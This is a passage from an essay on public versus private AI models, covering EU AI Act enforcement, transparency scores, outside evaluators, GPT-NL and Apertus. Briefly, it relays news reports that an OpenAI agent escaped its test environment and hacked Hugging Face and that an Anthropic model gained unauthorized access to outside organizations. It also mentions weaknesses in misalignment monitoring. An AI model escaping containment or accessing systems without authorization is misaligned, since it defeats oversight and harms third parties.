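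The public therefore gets a summary of one of the five layers. The Commission's AI Office, by contrast, has been able since August 2, 2026 to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. None of the four basic duties gives independent researchers more than the public gets, although Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch had asked for that.

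The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, says that an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and that an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

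Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies as of December 6, and that formal investigations could open before the end of the month. The Commission says its requests concern security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, which have little to do with the integrity of public knowledge.

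People outside the companies can also report problems to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a complaint form, a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on someone else's model. The maker of the history tutor could use that last channel to complain about OpenAI. The AI Office decides what to do with each complaint.

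Some companies have stopped disclosing information about their models that they used to publish voluntarily. The average score in the Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025, though part of the fall reflects stricter questions and the addition of new companies. The image generator Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI came last with 14 points each. Six of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. Newer models have since replaced all the ones scored.

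In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than the eight closed developers, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs. The other three open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, below the closed developers' average of about 35. So whether a company releases its weights is a poor guide to how much else it discloses.

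The companies have meanwhile begun to give a few outsiders access. Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

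METR has its access because Anthropic chose to grant it. Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but those examiners work for the state and stay whether or not the bank wants them there. The arrangement can still reveal things the public would otherwise never learn. In October METR also published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR tentatively agreed, but some examples led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Those examples were left out of the public version, so readers can't check them.

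## What it means for a model to be public

Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch call a model public if it is a utility accessible to all. "Public" also commonly means publicly funded or accountable to the public. A public library is usually all three, since anyone may use it, the town pays for it, and its managers answer to an elected council. AI models often have some of these features without the others.

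Almost anyone can use the free version of ChatGPT, although OpenAI answers to its board and shareholders. If a ministry built a model for its staff, taxpayers would fund it and a minister would answer for it, but the public could not use it.

Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, define "public AI" as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. A law that made OpenAI serve every customer at a regulated price might satisfy the commentary's definition but would not satisfy theirs.

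### Open without being public, and the reverse

Loes is a free Dutch chatbot that appears to be privately run. Its makers fine-tune existing open models on Dutch conversations and publish both the resulting models and the data they used. Their claim that users can therefore trace a skewed answer to its source is only partly true, because most of the chatbot's knowledge comes from the original model's pretraining, and other people decided whether to publish that data. The makers of Loes are unusually open, but they could close the service at any time without asking anyone.

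GPT-NL is closer to the opposite case, a model that is public but not open. Dutch public bodies are building it with public money, but anyone who wants the weights has to apply for them. Switzerland's Apertus is both open and public.

| Model | Can anyone use it? | Does public money pay for it? | Do its makers answer to the public? | What can outsiders download? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free version | Yes, while OpenAI offers it | No | No | Nothing |
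| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes, with enough hardware | No | No | Weights |
| Loes | Yes, while its makers offer it | Apparently not | No | Weights and fine-tuning data |
| GPT-NL | Not yet | Yes | Yes, through public bodies | Code and much of the training data |
| Apertus | Yes | Yes | Yes, through public universities | Weights, code and documented training data |

### Four proposals

Vincent and colleagues describe three forms that public AI could take. A "public option" would be a state-backed service that competes with private ones. If OpenAI raised its prices, the company that sells schools a history tutor could switch to the public service. A national AI agency would build and run models itself, much as a national health service runs hospitals. Library-like organizations would offer a choice of models, with staff to help people use them.

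The public option depends most on the quality of the state's own model, because OpenAI can ignore a competitor that nobody wants to use. A library could stock the best open-weight models, whoever made them. Vincent and colleagues accept that public AI could become irrelevant if it is not competitive. They add that citizens could help govern it through hearings or votes, but leave the method to each country.

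*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes putting training data under public control while leaving the models in private hands. A national "data trust", whose trustees would report to the legislature, would collect text from the web and the human feedback that developers use in fine-tuning. Commercial developers would license this data for a percentage of their revenue, and the trust would check that they used no other data. The royalties would support people who contribute to the digital commons, such as artists. Canada already does something similar with a levy on cassettes and CDs. The trust could also require audits or limits on how much text a customer may generate.

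The trust is meant to solve a bargaining problem. A novelist who withholds one book from OpenAI has no leverage, because the model would be about as good without it, but a trust that controlled nearly all the text would have a lot. Companies can already scrape the web, though, so the trust would need a law or some strong incentive to make them pay. Chan and colleagues also worry that developers will come to rely on text written by other models, which would weaken the trust's position. The plan is also somewhat ironic, because the state would have to fence off the commons, at least against companies, in order to charge for it.

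Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, start from the problem that most people cannot do anything with a file of model weights. They imagine a free library so large that nobody can find a book without hiring a guide, which means the knowledge in its books is no longer free. A school that downloads an open model needs hardware to run it, people to adapt it and someone to watch for safety problems. OpenAI can also learn from its users' questions and corrections, whereas the equivalent data for an open model is scattered among everyone who runs a copy.

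Tan and colleagues therefore want public money to pay for hosting and adaptation as well as pretraining. Companies already host open models cheaply, and sometimes for free, but they can stop. Alibaba withdrew the free version of its programming tool Qwen Code in April 2026. Tan belongs to the Public AI Network, which campaigns for this kind of provision, so the paper is partly advocacy.

The *White Paper on Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) treats publicness as a matter of degree. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung commissioned the paper, and Open Future, a European think tank, published it. Its "gradient of publicness" places a project between fully public and fully private according to its accessibility and openness, the purposes it serves and who controls it. By these criteria, GPT-NL can be more public than DeepSeek-R1 in its control but less public in its accessibility.

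Sieker and colleagues recommend public computing power for fully open projects, shared datasets with safeguards against companies that would only extract value from them, and one state-of-the-art "capstone" model alongside smaller specialized ones. They do not expect governments to own every part of the chain.

### The role of universities

Van Dijck returned to the subject in *Digitale autonomie en het onderwijs in tijden van AI en Big Tech*, the 2026 Kohnstamm lecture, an annual Dutch lecture on education. The last part concerns universities' dependence on American technology companies. In 2019, the rectors and other representatives of the Dutch universities warned about this dependence in a letter to the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, which van Dijck also signed. They were mainly concerned that companies were exploiting students' data. In April 2025, more than 2,500 university employees sent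 their boards an open letter that van Dijck helped start.

By then van Dijck was also worried about governments, citing signs that research data, for example on climate change, had disappeared on the orders of the American government. Her remedy is a "public stack", a full set of digital services from cloud storage and search engines to chatbots and teaching software, which universities would help to develop and support. The stack would protect universities from political and religious pressure as well as commercial influence.

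In the lecture, van Dijck lists three projects and calls them small steps: a chat application that the University of Amsterdam manages itself, GPT-NL, and a planned "AI factory" in Groningen for training large models. An application is the easiest layer for a university to control, but controlling it achieves less if someone else owns the model underneath.

This goes further than the 2023 definition of "public". Van Dijck would object even if a company gave every student free access to its chatbot, as OpenAI does at California State University, because the company would own the infrastructure and the university would have little say in it.

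### GPT-NL

The Dutch economics ministry pledged €13.5 million for GPT-NL, according to TNO's *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023). TNO, the national organization for applied research, is building the model with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and schools. About 25 people work on it. They started from scratch because an existing model may have been trained on text that its developer had no right to use. Training began in June 2025, according to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025), and covered more than 1 trillion tokens by TNO's count.

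The Dutch commercial news publishers agreed, through their trade association NDP Nieuwsmedia, to supply the project with decades of archives in return for payment. The team says that no other AI project has reached such a deal with all the publishers in a country. Data suppliers also receive part of the revenue and may join a Content Board, which has a say in the model's future.

The team originally planned to let suppliers leave whenever they liked. According to TNO's progress report *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), this proved unrealistic because removing one newspaper's articles would mean retraining the model and making every customer switch to the new version. Departing suppliers can now either have the team try to keep their content out of the model's answers or continue to be paid until the next version comes out.

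The researchers have published much of the remaining data. In *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) describe 36 billion tokens of Dutch that no other training collection contains, along with about 207 billion tokens of English, 232 billion of computer code and 48 billion of German and Danish. Dutch makes up only about 7% of a corpus that they call "Dutch-first", which suggests that little freely licensed Dutch text exists. The team planned to publish only descriptions of the copyrighted material.

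GPT-NL's weights are available on request, at a price that covers running costs, as the terms of the subsidy require (Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live*, 2026). TNO's *GPT‑NL* gives another reason for the controlled license. The team wants to know who has the model so that it can tell them when, for example, a supplier withdraws its data. Treating publishers fairly has therefore made the model less open. DeepSeek did the reverse with R1, releasing the weights and withholding the data.

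Early results are modest, although the GPT-NL team had far less money than OpenAI. The team reports that GPT-NL summarizes text better than "ChatGPT-3", which Computer Weekly takes to mean GPT-3, a model from 2020. Commercial chatbots already write good Dutch, but they sometimes miss the cultural context, according to *Les chatbots parlent-ils vraiment néerlandais ?* (2026). The case for GPT-NL therefore depends more on who controls the model than on how well it writes.

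Five pilots began in early 2026:

- Gem, a chatbot that nearly 30 municipalities use, is trying the model for residents' questions.
- HIP, a tool that helps civil servants write clearer letters, is comparing it with its current model.
- The interior ministry is testing it in an assistant that answers questions about government services.
- The Forensic Institute is fine-tuning it to sort evidence.
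- TNO is trying it on confidential work.

The interior ministry pays for the first three, and the other two belong to organizations that are building the model, so none of the five shows whether an outsider would choose the model. The KB, the national library, joined in June with a study of whether GPT-NL can help people search its old newspapers and books. In November, TNO announced a newsroom test with DPG Media, a large commercial publisher. This test is harder because DPG can easily buy something else.

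TNO had planned a wider release of GPT-NL for the second half of 2026, and in June the KB expected a public version at the end of the year. As of early December, the public version does not appear to be out. GPT-NL is already publicly funded and controlled, but it is not yet a utility accessible to all. Even after the release, people without their own hardware will need a hosted version, which the team is still developing.

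### Apertus and the cost of a public model

Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. People can download the weights or use the model for free through the Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit that pools donated computing power from several countries. Tan and colleagues describe the utility as the model's main host.

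Swiss public institutions and a charity divide the work of a public utility. The institutions built Apertus and are responsible for it, while the charity provides much of the access to it and depends on donors. If the donors withdrew, Apertus would still be open, but far fewer people could use it.

A standard rule of thumb gives the computation needed to train such a model. For each token, the model performs about two operations per weight to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how each weight should change. The total is therefore six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion weights, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

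6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

That is 20 times the figure for GPT-3, by the same rule. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train. Apertus took about one-sixteenth of that, so the gap between it and most of those models is at most about 16-fold and could be much smaller. A few wealthy countries acting together could close that gap.

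They would not necessarily get a model as good as Claude. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in abilities to better algorithms, which companies often keep secret. The estimate for Apertus also covers only pretraining, not the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that come later or the experiments and failed attempts that precede a successful run. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

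It also does not include the cost of running the model, which matters more for a utility than for a research project. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, so a 1,000-token answer from Apertus takes about 1.4 × 10^14 operations. About 45 billion such answers would use as much computation as all of pretraining. If all 18 million people in the Netherlands asked ten questions a day, they would reach that number in about eight months.

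### Objections to public provision

Public models are weaker than the best commercial ones, and fewer people use them. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, has received more than 10 million hours of processor time on four supercomputers, yet Tan and colleagues call the quality of its models "still unremarkable" beside DeepSeek's. Its latest model, Prelude 9B, has only 9 billion parameters. It came out in December with its weights, training code, logs and much of its data, as WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026) reports.

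Downloads show a similar gap. As of January 2026, one of Meta's small Llama models had about 6 million downloads a month, against 170,000 for a comparable model from the nonprofit OLMo project. One exception is an audio model from LAION, a nonprofit that trains its models on public supercomputers. The model has 14 million downloads a month, though an audio model is much cheaper to build than a good chatbot.

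Saskia Lensink, GPT-NL's product manager, replies that "good enough" may be what Europe needs (IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up*, 2026). This is plausible for letters about housing benefits but less convincing as an answer to the commentary, because people who keep getting their facts from closed chatbots gain little from an inspectable model they never use. Monterie (2026), in *Ai-model met ruim 400 miljard parameters wint Europese ai-competitie*, reports that a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won a European competition to build a larger open model, with over 400 billion weights. Because a company leads the project, the model could be open without being public in the fuller sense.

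Public models also depend on foreign chips. The Swiss trained Apertus on Nvidia hardware, and Sieker and colleagues warn that reliance on dominant suppliers limits what public projects can do. Still, depending on a chipmaker is safer than depending on a model provider. If Nvidia refused to sell Switzerland its next chips, the ones already in the supercomputer would keep working, whereas OpenAI can change or withdraw a model overnight.

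A more serious worry is that states can censor or misuse the models they own. A government embarrassed by the state of the Dutch dikes before the 1953 flood could make its chatbot downplay the subject. Van Dijck's example of the missing climate data shows that this concern is realistic, and it is a reason to have universities rather than ministries run public models. If the operator also publishes the weights and training data of every version, outsiders can compare them and see what changed. A public model therefore arguably needs to be open even more than a private one does.

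Misuse is harder to prevent. Software that sorts evidence for forensic investigators could also help a less scrupulous state search its citizens' messages. But such a state could already use any open-weight model to do this, so refusing to build public models would hardly stop it.

Tan and colleagues also respond to the charge that public projects are slow, wasteful and easily captured by private interests, citing GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. A critic could list as many failed government IT projects. Tan and colleagues argue more convincingly that governments already spend a lot on AI, mostly by buying it, and could attach conditions to that money.

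A final objection is that regulation may achieve more than a public model for less money. A regulator doesn't need a supercomputer, and its rules apply to the models people actually use. The EU's AI Office can already demand documents and access from OpenAI, which spending on GPT-NL would not secure. The objection seems right about inspection. Tan and colleagues reply that rules can restrain a company but do little to guarantee everyone access. A universal-service law could help, but it could not easily force a foreign company to stay in the market.

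Vincent and colleagues add that officials learn things by building AI that they would not learn by writing rules. GPT-NL provides some evidence for this. According to Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026), the French privacy regulator adjusted its guidance in light of the project, and the Dutch regulator has cited the model as an example of what privacy law allows.
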